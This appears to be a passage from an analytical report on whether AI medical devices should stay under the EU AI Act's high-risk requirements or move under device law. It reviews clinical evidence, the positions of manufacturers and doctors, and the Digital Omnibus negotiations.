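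This is the kind of performance drift that CPME and HOPE had in mind, and it partly supports their case. Monitoring caught the problem quickly, and Article 26 of the AI Act would require hospitals to monitor the systems they use. But the researchers also found that results varied a lot from week to week, which makes real drift hard to detect when fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. A small hospital could monitor as required and still miss the drift. Certification could help if the notified body approved a recalibration plan in advance.

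Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were too few cancers among women of mixed ethnicity to rule out a disadvantage, and the AI tended to overestimate the risk for Asian women. Nearly 116,000 mammograms were too few to settle the question for some groups, so most manufacturers will struggle to settle it before certification. Article 10 can oblige them to look for bias, but they may still have too few patients to detect it.

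The benefit of AI also seems to depend on where its developers trained it. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) pooled comparisons of AI models and practitioners in real clinical settings. In the country or city where a model was built, the AI was right in 82.9% of cases and practitioners in 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI was right in 74.1% and practitioners in 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results combine many models and tasks, so they don't predict how a given product will perform. But a hospital in a small EU country will mostly buy AI developed elsewhere, so it has good reason to ask for results from patients like its own.

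### How doctors use the advice

Oversight helps only if doctors notice when the AI is wrong. The studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) include a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to under half. The experiment used test cases, and the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so it can't show how many errors automation bias causes in hospitals.

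Similar behaviour appears with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. However, general language models are usually not medical devices.

Dratsch's results suggest that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 is meant to foster, is useful but may not be enough, since years of experience only partly protected the radiologists. Training might work better than a warning in the manual, but it depends on the hospital and therefore on Article 26.

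Relying on AI may also affect how doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI program in late 2021. The program marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the centres switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction, counting how many found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. With AI switched on, it was 25.3%, which was not significantly different from the rate before the introduction.

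If that is right, a trial that compares examinations with and without AI at the same centre could find a benefit partly because the doctors had become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues made this point about earlier trials.

There are other possible explanations for the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. With more patients to see, doctors may have examined each one faster, but the researchers had no data on how long examinations took. The decline was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The study is a reason for concern, but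 it is far from proof that AI erodes doctors' skills.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: without AI, with it, and without it again. The table shows how many examinations found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

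| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found clearly more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears once the researchers adjust for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, AI made no measurable difference, either during use or afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, a modest loss of skill is possible, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely.

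The results don't necessarily conflict. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggested that the loss may be temporary. The studies also used different AI programs, and one counted polyps while the other counted adenomas, which are only one type of polyp.

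Whichever study is closer to the truth, the law hardly addresses the problem. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to decide not to use a system, but this is a real safeguard only if they can still do the work without it. Neither the AI Act nor the MDR expressly requires hospitals to maintain that ability. The closest provision is Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires them to have competent staff.

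### Recalls in the United States

When a device is faulty, the manufacturer may have to recall it, which means correcting it or taking it off the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-authorised AI devices against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). More than half of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices that go through the 510(k) procedure. Devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

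*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 903 devices from the same FDA list and found a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after accounting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the risk of recall was only 1.39 times as high for devices with missing information about studies. The uncertainty range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers still described the result as an increased likelihood because their test required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

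Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. In Ren and colleagues' data, 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, and the reported problems included overheating, electrical faults and contamination. Standalone software had a recall rate of only 2.1%. Large manufacturers also tend to have more units in use and more staff looking for faults, so a recall can be a sign that monitoring works.

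Even if missing clinical studies do lead to recalls, this is mainly an argument for the MDR, which requires clinical evidence. Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used the device were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. The AI Act is more relevant to these problems, since better instructions under Article 13 and a design that supports oversight under Article 14 might prevent some of them. However, the MDR's rules on use error already have the same aim.

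### What no study can show yet

No study can compare patients' outcomes with and without the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because the requirements don't apply to devices until August 2028. Every European product in these studies reached the market under device law alone. Manufacturers can fairly point out that the MASAI trial had good results without the AI Act, and the doctors can reply that the program in the Swiss study also had a CE mark, but neither example settles whether the Act would make devices safer. A notified body applying Article 10 might have noticed the shortage of Philips images. It might also have accepted the company's data, or the sampling rules might have meant that it never examined that product's documentation.

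The American studies can show what goes wrong with AI devices, but not how often it would happen in Europe. Ren and colleagues searched for safety notices in 18 European countries and found them for 39 of the 903 devices. But they started from the FDA's list, so they would have missed any product sold only in Europe.

If devices stay in Section A, researchers may be able to compare models that meet the requirements with models that don't after 2028. Models already on sale by then can stay on the market without complying, while newer ones have to comply. Researchers would need to account for the fact that newer models are likely to be better anyway.

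### Certification, trust and uptake

In their review of 173 radiology products, Antonissen and colleagues described adoption as limited, even though every product had a CE mark. They considered uncertainty about clinical value the most important barrier, and also named concerns about data privacy, difficulty fitting AI into existing work, and unclear financial returns. This suggests that the lack of proper certification, which CPME and HOPE blamed for the slow adoption of AI, is at most part of the explanation.

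This doesn't refute CPME and HOPE, because some products carry a CE mark without a notified body's involvement, and certification under the AI Act would cover more than the existing mark. But a hospital that doubts whether a program helps its patients needs clinical studies, which the AI Act doesn't require. If the Act makes certification slower or more expensive, it could reduce the number of products available.

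In the Norwegian trial, some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing, and false alarms could be tiring. Pedersen and colleagues thought that experienced doctors might be less enthusiastic about software meant to improve their work.

A survey asking doctors whether they would trust a certified product more would be weak evidence of what they would actually use. Whether hospitals bought more AI after certification became stricter would be better evidence. But more trust would not always be better for patients. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment made most of their mistakes because they trusted the supposed AI when it was wrong. Certification would help patients most if doctors could learn from it when a program is likely to fail, for example on a particular make of scanner, so that they knew when to rely on their own judgement.

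## Why do manufacturers want one set of rules, and what is the reply?

Manufacturers' associations say they accept legal regulation of medical AI but object to having two laws do it. Olbrechts (2026), a director of MedTech Europe, which represents device companies across Europe, warned in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* against simplification that would remove duties specific to AI, and wanted the MDR and IVDR to contain them instead. BVMed, the German association of medical technology companies, called this a "sector-first approach" in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026). COCIR, which represents makers of imaging equipment and health care software, signed a joint letter published in March by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association. More than 50 associations signed the letter, including those of medicine and construction equipment producers, so its scope was much wider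 than medical devices.

### Pathology software and glucose monitors

MedTech Europe's basic argument is that device law already sets strict requirements for safety and performance, and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar", as MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) put it. Olbrechts gave two examples. A company whose AI software helps pathologists to detect cancer must already demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety over the product's life and monitor it after sale. A separate procedure for the AI would repeat all this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". (Olbrechts placed the software under the MDR, but software that examines tissue samples normally falls under the IVDR, which has equivalent duties.)

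The second example is a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. Olbrechts argued that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so the same framework should cover both.

The glucose monitor is the better example. When a patient sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can make it read too low, and a program that predicts dangerously low glucose may then raise a false alarm. An engineer who examined only the program might find nothing wrong with it. The AI Act also adds less for this device than for others, because a patient who wears the monitor at home is not a deployer and has no duties under Article 26.

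The pathology example is less convincing. Laboratories stain and scan tissue in different ways, and a company may have trained its program on slides from only a few of them. Under device law, a good study across many laboratories would reveal the problem. But Article 10 of the AI Act would let the notified body ask about the training slides directly, and Article 26 would require a hospital laboratory to ensure that the slides it feeds into the program are suitable. The IVDR has no express equivalent of either safety check.

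### What companies may combine

The AI Act does not put the pathology company through a separate procedure. German health technology associations acknowledged in July 2025 that Article 43(3) allows a single assessment under device law, in a letter that BVMed signed for them (BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, 2025). Even so, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) described machinery makers as having escaped a "double conformity assessment", and said that device companies still faced overlapping obligations. For devices, only the complaint about overlapping obligations is accurate. The AI Act lets a manufacturer combine a good deal, but each provision leaves some additional work:

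| Provision | What the company can combine | What it still has to do for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(2) | Testing, reporting and documentation, within its device procedures | The AI tests themselves |
| Article 9(10) | Risk management, in one process | Consider fundamental rights and test against thresholds set in advance |
| Article 11(2) | Technical documentation, in one file | Describe the training data, the model's design and the oversight measures |
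| Article 17(3) | Quality management, in one system | Add procedures for managing data, among others |
| Article 43(3) | Conformity assessment, by one notified body | Find a body that is qualified for AI |
| Article 47(3) | The EU declaration of conformity | Take responsibility for compliance with both laws |
| Article 72(4) | Monitoring after sale, under one plan | Collect data on continued compliance with the AI requirements |
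| Article 73(10) | Reports of deaths and injuries, through the device system | Report breaches of fundamental rights separately |

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to explain how to use some of these provisions. According to the European Union, guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) are due by 1 August 2027, and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027.

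Most of the work in the right-hand column doesn't duplicate work under the MDR. A company that adds a chapter on training data to its technical file, for example, does so because the AI Act requires something that the MDR doesn't expressly require. It would have to write the same chapter if the Commission copied Article 10 of the AI Act into the MDR. Moving devices to Section B would save this work only if the Commission left the requirement out, which MedTech Europe says it does not want.

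### The duplication that remains

Software updates are a real case of duplication, because each law has its own test for changes. In *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), MedTech Europe asked lawmakers to align the AI Act's test with the guidance for devices. BVMed wanted the Commission to recognise that device law already controls many such changes, including periodic retraining, adjustments to local conditions and model replacements that the company has documented in advance. This is reasonable for planned changes, and MDCG has gone some way towards it. It's harder to accept for retraining without a plan, which could produce a model that performs worse for some patients. Moving devices to Section B would eliminate one of the two tests, a practical advantage that the doctors' letters don't address.

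Manufacturers could also face two sets of rules for risk management. Device companies use the international standard ISO 14971 to identify and control hazards. MedTech Europe feared that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would write an AI standard that diverges from it, so that a company might have to analyse the risk of a missed tumour by two methods. The association wanted authorities to accept compliance with the device framework, where appropriate, as compliance with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The Commission can do this without moving devices, through the delegated acts due in August 2027. Article 40 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to specify that AI standards must be consistent with product standards. But a company planning its next product now cannot know how useful either measure will be.

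Companies also worry about testing before sale. A manufacturer must test a new device on patients to get the clinical evidence the MDR requires, and under device law such a trial does not count as placing the product on the market. The AI Act has no matching exemption, so BVMed feared in 2025 that companies would have to meet all the high-risk requirements before they could run the trial. By March 2026 MedTech Europe accepted that MDCG guidance had helped in practice, but it still wanted an explicit exemption. The Omnibus has since extended the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to products under Annex I, without affecting other laws on such tests. That makes a standstill in clinical research unlikely, although an explicit exemption for investigational devices would have been simpler.

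The meaning of human oversight in a hospital is less settled. BVMed asked whether Article 26 requires a formal appointment where national rules already assign responsibility, and whether only doctors may oversee a system or specially trained nurses and technicians may too. The article requires overseers to have competence, training and authority but doesn't name a profession, so it seems to allow nurses. Hospitals would still benefit from an official answer, and manufacturers need to know whom to write the instructions for.

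The associations had another problem with definitions, because device law has no concept of a "safety component". There was a worry that any AI inside a device would count as one. The Omnibus largely resolved this by narrowing the definition, but the change doesn't help diagnostic software sold on its own.

### Late standards and scarce assessors

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Without them, it has to convince its notified body that it meets each requirement. The standards for the AI Act are late, and the European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

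MedTech Europe wanted the high-risk rules to apply two years after a formal finding that standards, guidance and notified bodies were ready. It considered even August 2028 unrealistic for devices. BVMed asked for an adjustment period of at least 24 months. Lawmakers instead set a fixed date of 2 August 2028, one year after the original date for devices. If the main standards came out in early 2028, companies would have only months to apply them.

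The lack of standards is a good reason to apply the rules later but a weak reason to change which law applies, because AI requirements in the MDR would need standards too. Lawmakers did move machinery to Section B, but its manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until the machinery law has its own AI standards. Machinery companies may therefore be waiting for the same standards as device companies.

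The other bottleneck is the supply of notified bodies. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025) counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR in October 2025, almost all of which could assess software. BVMed concluded that they had proven expertise and asked authorities to extend their designation to AI without a full new procedure. However, permission to assess software does not show that a body employs anyone who can judge the training data of a neural network. Olbrechts conceded that specialist skills are "not uniformly present" among notified bodies. According to MedTech Europe, in March 2026 many member states had yet to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies under the AI Act. Neither association said how long certification takes now or how much time the AI Act would add.

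The Omnibus lets a notified body seek designation under both laws through a single application and a unified assessment, where device law provides for such a procedure. It also lets bodies that already work under device law assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the Omnibus took effect. That period ends before the requirements apply to devices, so it mainly helps companies that want an early assessment. By August 2028, manufacturers will depend on how many bodies have applied for designation under the AI Act and how quickly authorities process the applications.

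MedTech Europe welcomed the single application but pointed out that two legal acts still govern designation and notified bodies must compete with other industries for AI experts. Moving devices to Section B would remove the second designation but would not increase the number of experts. A notified body would need AI experts under either law unless it stopped examining the AI closely.

### What the cost figures show

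DIGITALEUROPE estimated that leaving Section A would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The figure refers to the machinery deal and is based on a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, both of which have ties to the industry. A device company normally already has a quality management system and a notified body, so its extra costs may be lower than those of a machinery maker that has neither. Choosing between Section A and Section B requires knowing how much of the money pays for duplicate work and how much pays for AI checks that device law would have to require anyway.

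DIGITALEUROPE also cited a projection that the AI Act would reduce AI investment by nearly 20%. The Center for Data Innovation published that projection in July 2021, almost three years before lawmakers adopted the Act, and it is not specific to medical devices.

According to DIGITALEUROPE, 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or innovative growing firms, and companies no longer launch their devices in the EU first. If companies now launch elsewhere first, the AI Act's high-risk requirements can hardly be the main reason, because they do not apply to devices yet. Some companies may be reacting to them in advance, but the cost and slowness of complying with device law are a more obvious explanation. The Omnibus offers small and medium-sized companies a simplified way to set up the quality management system that the AI Act requires, but device makers gain little from this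 because the MDR already requires them to have such a system.

BVMed warned that established and safe devices could disappear from the EU market if the regulatory system did not work. The transition rules for device models already on sale weaken this warning, though they protect a scanner with unchanged software better than a program that its maker retrains every year.

It is also hard to check how many devices are already disappearing from the market. Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), which represents Germany's statutory social insurers, criticised the lack of robust public data on withdrawals, supply shortages and special national approvals. Its comments were about the device revision as a whole, for which the Commission had relied heavily on stakeholder feedback.

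### Positions outside the two camps

The German Medical Association shares some of the manufacturers' complaints. It asked the Commission to amend the MDR in 2022, and it supports the revision's aim of making conformity assessment faster and cheaper. As an alternative to keeping devices in Section A, it proposed writing the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into the MDR, which would give manufacturers the single law they want without reducing the duties. The association argued that human oversight is too important to leave to delegated acts alone and must be in the regulation itself. Under EU law, the Commission may use delegated acts only for non-essential elements of a law, which supports the general point. The association also noted that the MDR has no concept of a deployer, so lawmakers would have to add one.

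The association would combine lighter checks before sale with stronger protection for injured patients. The MDR requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for claims. The Commission's bill would delete this rule, but the association wants to keep it and perhaps make liability insurance compulsory. It cited the scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP, whose insurance, required by French law, compensated victims in France but not elsewhere. If a small AI company went bankrupt after its software had missed a series of cancers, patients could likewise win in court but receive no compensation.

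The TÜV-Verband, whose members test and certify products, wants to keep devices under the AI Act. In a statement of 30 September 2026, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, it warned that the device revision could undo what lawmakers had agreed in the Omnibus. Mathea Essinger, who heads its Brussels office, said the reform must not be a pretext for removing the AI rules. On 3 December it added that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients.

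The association's entry in the German lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists independent third-party testing and the retention of recertification among its aims, and manufacturers pay for both. But its members would still certify devices in Section B, so other parts of the bill, such as the end of regular recertification, threaten their income more directly. Not all certifiers share the same position. DNV, a Norwegian notified body, told Medical Device Network that closer harmonisation between the AI Act and the MDR was a "real opportunity" to streamline assessments.

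In their paper for Health Action International, van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu rejected the duplication argument altogether. They pointed out that lawmakers designed the AI Act to fit into existing device procedures. Like the coalition that wrote to lawmakers in April, they argued that removing devices would only shift the complexity into separate rules for each sector. Both were arguing against abolishing Section A for all products. This argument is weaker for medical devices alone, because the Commission would have to write new rules under only two laws, the MDR and the IVDR, and could write them together.

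TMF (2025), a German network for medical research, said that the EU's device regulations, the MDR and IVDR, burden university hospitals and publicly funded projects out of proportion to the actual risks. This supports the call for simpler rules. But TMF also said that many of the provisions do not fit software and AI. If so, the regulations would need considerable rewriting before they could replace the AI Act. CPME and HOPE made a similar argument.

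Others have called for simplification in more general terms. DIHK (2026), the association of German chambers of commerce, said the AI Act leads to overlapping regulation of medical software. Experts at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in health care products (RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*).

### Which disagreements are about substance

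MedTech Europe, CPME and HOPE all want a single assessment by the device's notified body, and all say they support requirements on data, transparency and human oversight. Much of the dispute is about which law should contain those requirements. If the MDR and IVDR contained Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act word for word from August 2028, a notified body could ask the pathology company the same questions as it would under that Act.

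The Commission's bill would only oblige the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account in any new rules, although MedTech Europe wrote that devices in Section B would remain "fully subject" to them. Olbrechts was more careful. He wanted specific AI requirements in Annex I of the MDR, "explicitly reflecting" Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act and with clear dates of application. His proposal is stricter than the Commission's bill and fairly close to the German Medical Association's alternative. He also shared the critics' concern about a period in which neither set of rules clearly applied.

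Section 3 of that chapter includes Article 26, so Olbrechts's proposal, taken literally, would preserve the hospitals' duties. Lawmakers would have to put those duties in a separate article rather than in Annex I. Manufacturers have little reason to oppose such an article, since their customers would have to comply with it.

BVMed differs from the doctors on substance. It would add only the AI requirements that the MDR does not already cover, which raises the question of who decides what is covered. In the 2025 letter, BVMed argued that human oversight in Article 14 largely matches requirements already in Annex I of the MDR. A legislator who agreed might add nothing on human oversight, whereas the German Medical Association wants an explicit reference to it. Fundamental rights raise a similar problem. The argument that AI risk is inseparable from device risk holds for a false glucose reading,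 but not for a program that is safe for everyone but useful only to some groups of patients.

BVMed also wanted fewer devices to count as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts certain systems with a use listed in Annex III from that category if they pose no significant risk, and BVMed asked lawmakers to extend the exemption to devices. It argued that Rule 11 makes almost all AI in diagnostic software high-risk, regardless of the actual danger. That is a fair criticism of Rule 11, but the exemption would free some devices from the high-risk duties, whichever law imposed them.

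Manufacturers could lose from the move to Section B that they are asking for, because it would end their permission under Article 4a to use sensitive data to counter bias. MedTech Europe strongly supports that article, although it finds some of the conditions stricter than general data protection law. Article 4a is also outside the sections that Olbrechts wanted to copy, and a list of safety requirements could not easily replace a legal basis for processing personal data.

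## How have the EU institutions answered?

Parliament and the Council have adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 and left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, as CPME and HOPE had asked. They are still working on the revision of the medical device rules, which contains the Commission's proposal to move devices to Section B. Health ministers agreed on the Council's position only on 8 December 2026.

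### Two proposals from one Commission

In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission expected AI medical devices to stay under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It proposed that a notified body should need only one application to work under both the AI Act and a Section A law, and gave the MDR and the IVDR as examples of such laws. The Commission also wanted to let manufacturers test the AI in Annex I products under real-world conditions, and to leave supervision of that AI with each sector's authorities.

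For device companies, the main change was the date when the high-risk rules would start to apply. Under the original AI Act, that date was 2 August 2027. The Commission wanted the rules to apply 12 months after it had confirmed that companies had enough support from standards, common specifications or guidelines, and no later than 2 August 2028. This would have made it less likely that companies had to comply without standards, but they would not have known their exact deadline until the Commission decided.

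A month later the Commission proposed taking devices out of Section A after all. The title of its device revision lists an amendment to the AI Act concerning "the list of Union harmonisation legislation". Lawmakers now had one Commission text that made it easier for notified bodies to assess devices under the AI Act, and another that would have made that improvement useless for devices.

### Parliament's vote to empty Section A

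Parliament gave the Omnibus to its internal market and civil liberties committees. Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara drafted the committees' text as rapporteurs. The committees' *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (European Parliament, 2026) is dated 19 March, nine days after the doctors' and hospitals' letter. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its amendments and sent the bill back to the committees for negotiations with the Council.

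The amendments deleted Section A and moved all its laws, including the MDR and the IVDR, to Section B. Parliament argued that applying the AI Act alongside product law could create overlaps, legal uncertainty and costs without better protecting health, safety or fundamental rights. It wanted to close any remaining gaps through each sector's own law.

Rather than simply drop the high-risk requirements, Parliament added twelve articles to the AI Act, one for each product law. The article on the MDR uses almost the same wording as the Commission's device revision, with two additions. The more important one provides that the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" under the MDR. A notified body could therefore have checked training data, logging and human oversight under device law without waiting for the Commission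 to write new rules. Under the Commission's own text for devices, none of these requirements would apply until the Commission acted.

Parliament's other addition barred the Commission from going beyond the AI Act when it wrote more detailed rules for high-risk AI. That would have reassured manufacturers but also stopped the Commission from requiring more of AI devices if experience in hospitals showed a need.

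The clause covered only the "relevant" requirements and did not identify them, so a manufacturer and its notified body could have disagreed about whether a given duty counted. It also referred to essential health and safety requirements, a term from other product laws. The MDR has no such category, and its Annex I contains "general safety and performance requirements" instead. A court would probably have read the first term as meaning the second, but lawmakers could have avoided the question by using the MDR's own term.

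More seriously, the clause covered only Articles 8 to 15. A hospital using the stroke program discussed earlier would no longer have had duties under Article 26, because Parliament's version of Article 2(2) did not apply that article to any product in Annex I. The notified body would also have lost its AI Act powers to examine training data and models. Parliament's text was therefore weaker than the existing law but clearly stronger than the Commission's device revision. It also partly addressed the April coalition's warning about having to amend around twelve laws, because Parliament had already drafted those amendments.

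The main texts on AI medical devices compare as follows:

| Text | Section for devices | What happens to Articles 8 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, Omnibus proposal, November 2025 | A | They apply directly, by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Commission, device revision, December 2025 | B | The Commission takes them into account if it writes new rules |
| Parliament, Omnibus amendments, March 2026 | B | The relevant ones count as requirements of the MDR and IVDR |
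| Omnibus as adopted, July 2026 | A | They apply directly from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits some of them |

### The agreement of 7 May

The Council, unlike Parliament, wanted medical devices to stay in Section A. The Commission's Omnibus proposal had left them there, so the Council did not need to amend it on this point.

Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws, became one of the hardest points in the negotiations. Observers had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the list delayed it, as Mondaq reported. Other high-risk duties in the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, so the postponement had to become law before then. The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May.

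Parliament gave way on medical devices. Only machinery moved to Section B, and the other product laws, including those on devices, stayed in Section A. The final text also restored, in more detail, the provisions on notified bodies that Parliament had deleted in March, such as the single application. But it adopted Parliament's preference for fixed dates over the Commission's conditional ones and for a narrower definition of a safety component, although the wording differs from Parliament's.

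Parliament approved the result on 16 June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The vote is a poor measure of support for the outcome on devices, because members had to accept or reject a package that also contained the new deadlines and a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

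### What the Omnibus settled for devices

The high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. A device that sorts emergency patients by urgency may be high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III, and the Omnibus doesn't specify which date prevails. On a literal reading, the earlier date could apply, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for December 2027.

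Much of the rest of the regulation only makes sense if devices stay in Section A. For example, its list of codes for notified bodies' areas of competence includes some for the product laws in Section A, with separate codes for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, and others for types of technology. To assess a program that reads mammograms, a notified body would need the code for medical devices and the one for AI that processes images and video. To assess a program that uses a language model to suggest diagnoses, it would need the code for generative AI, which even a body with long experience of X-ray software might not have.

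The regulation also deals with the slow appointment of national authorities to designate notified bodies under the AI Act, which manufacturers had raised as an obstacle. Where the single application is available, the authority that already designates notified bodies under device law now handles the AI Act application too, unless the member state chooses another. This makes it less likely that a notified body will have nowhere to apply, though it doesn't give the authority any AI experts.

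Small companies may supply their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. The Commission still has to draw up the form. The form will save less work than it seems to if the notified body then asks for the missing detail, which it may need to judge whether a dataset represents the intended patients.

Other provisions help device companies that build on someone else's AI. For example, a company that takes a general image analysis program and sells it as a tool for finding fractures becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must give that company the necessary documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The developer can easily avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its program into a high-risk system. Authorities can now impose fines for breaches of this duty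 and of the requirement that device companies have written agreements with suppliers of AI models and components.

Hospitals may benefit from a small change to Article 96, which lists the guidelines that the Commission must issue. The list now includes guidelines on Article 26, and these could answer BVMed's questions about who may oversee a system. But the Omnibus sets no deadline for them, so hospitals may have to organise oversight before they have an official answer.

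Lawmakers also told the Commission to ask the European standards organisations for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. For devices, such a standard might combine the usual hazard analysis with tests for bias, so that a company could use one method for both laws. This directly addresses manufacturers' fear of doing the same risk analysis twice, but the Commission only has to make the request "without undue delay", and standards take years to write. The Commission's guidelines on combining procedures, due by 1 August 2027, will probably come first.

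### Why machinery went the other way

In the recital on machinery, the European Union justified the move to Section B by saying that applying both laws might lead to overlaps. The Commission gives the same reason for devices. The recital also refers to the "specific nature" of machinery and its industry but does not explain what makes them different. One possible difference is that the machinery regulation is newer. It dates from 2023, and lawmakers wrote it with self-learning safety systems in mind, whereas the MDR and IVDR date from 2017 and do not mention AI.

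Manufacturers can cite this decision to show that Parliament and the Council accept Section B in principle. The doctors can reply that lawmakers considered the question for all the products in Section A and moved only one group to Section B, under conditions that are missing from the Commission's bill for devices.

### How the relief from duplicate duties works

The new Article 2(13) is the compromise for the products that stayed in Section A. It appears neither in the Commission's proposal nor in Parliament's amendments of March. Relief from a duplicate duty takes five steps:

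1. The Commission selects a duty in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 of the AI Act.
2. It identifies a requirement in a Section A law that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well.
3. It checks that limiting the duty would not reduce the overall protection under the AI Act.
4. It adopts a delegated act that specifies the systems concerned, the duty, the conditions and the extent of the relief.
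5. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

AI medical devices qualify because the MDR and the IVDR are Section A laws. But how much relief their manufacturers get depends on how many equivalents the Commission finds in device law.

Quality management is a strong candidate, since the Commission could limit Article 17 of the AI Act to the parts that device law does not already cover. Logging is a poor candidate because device law has no real equivalent. Risk management is in between because the MDR leaves out fundamental rights. The condition about overall protection makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that equivalent protection of health is enough, even though the article lists health, safety "or" fundamental rights.

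The mechanism leaves out the deployer duties in Article 26, the conformity assessment in Article 43, and monitoring and incident reporting under Articles 72 and 73. The lack of monitoring is a little surprising, because device law is strong on monitoring.

The timing limits how useful this will be. If the Commission adopts an act for devices on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and notifies it at once, the objection period ends in November 2027, or in February 2028 if it is extended. That would leave companies six to nine months between knowing for certain which duties apply and having to meet them. A company that designs a new device in early 2027 has to assume that all the duties will apply.

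The device revision further complicates matters because the Commission has to compare the AI Act with device laws that may soon change. But if lawmakers kept devices in Section A and wrote detailed AI requirements into the MDR, the Commission could treat those requirements as equivalents and switch off the matching AI Act duties one by one. That power lasts at least until July 2031, unless Parliament or the Council revokes it. Manufacturers would get much of the single set of rules they want, and no duty would lapse before its replacement existed. None of the institutions has proposed this combination, but the Omnibus already contains the legal means for it.

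### Did the letter make a difference?

The Omnibus kept devices in Section A and subject to the high-risk requirements, as CPME and HOPE had asked in March. The sequence of events gives little reason to think their letter caused this outcome. Members of the European Parliament were the letter's first addressees, and they voted for the opposite sixteen days after its date.

The Council's position is a simpler explanation for the outcome. Member states wanted devices to stay in Section A, the Commission's Omnibus text had left them there, and everyone needed a deal before August. Parliament was asking for a large change late in a short procedure. It may also have given way more easily because the revision of the device rules offered a second chance to discuss the question, though this is speculation, since the negotiators met in private.

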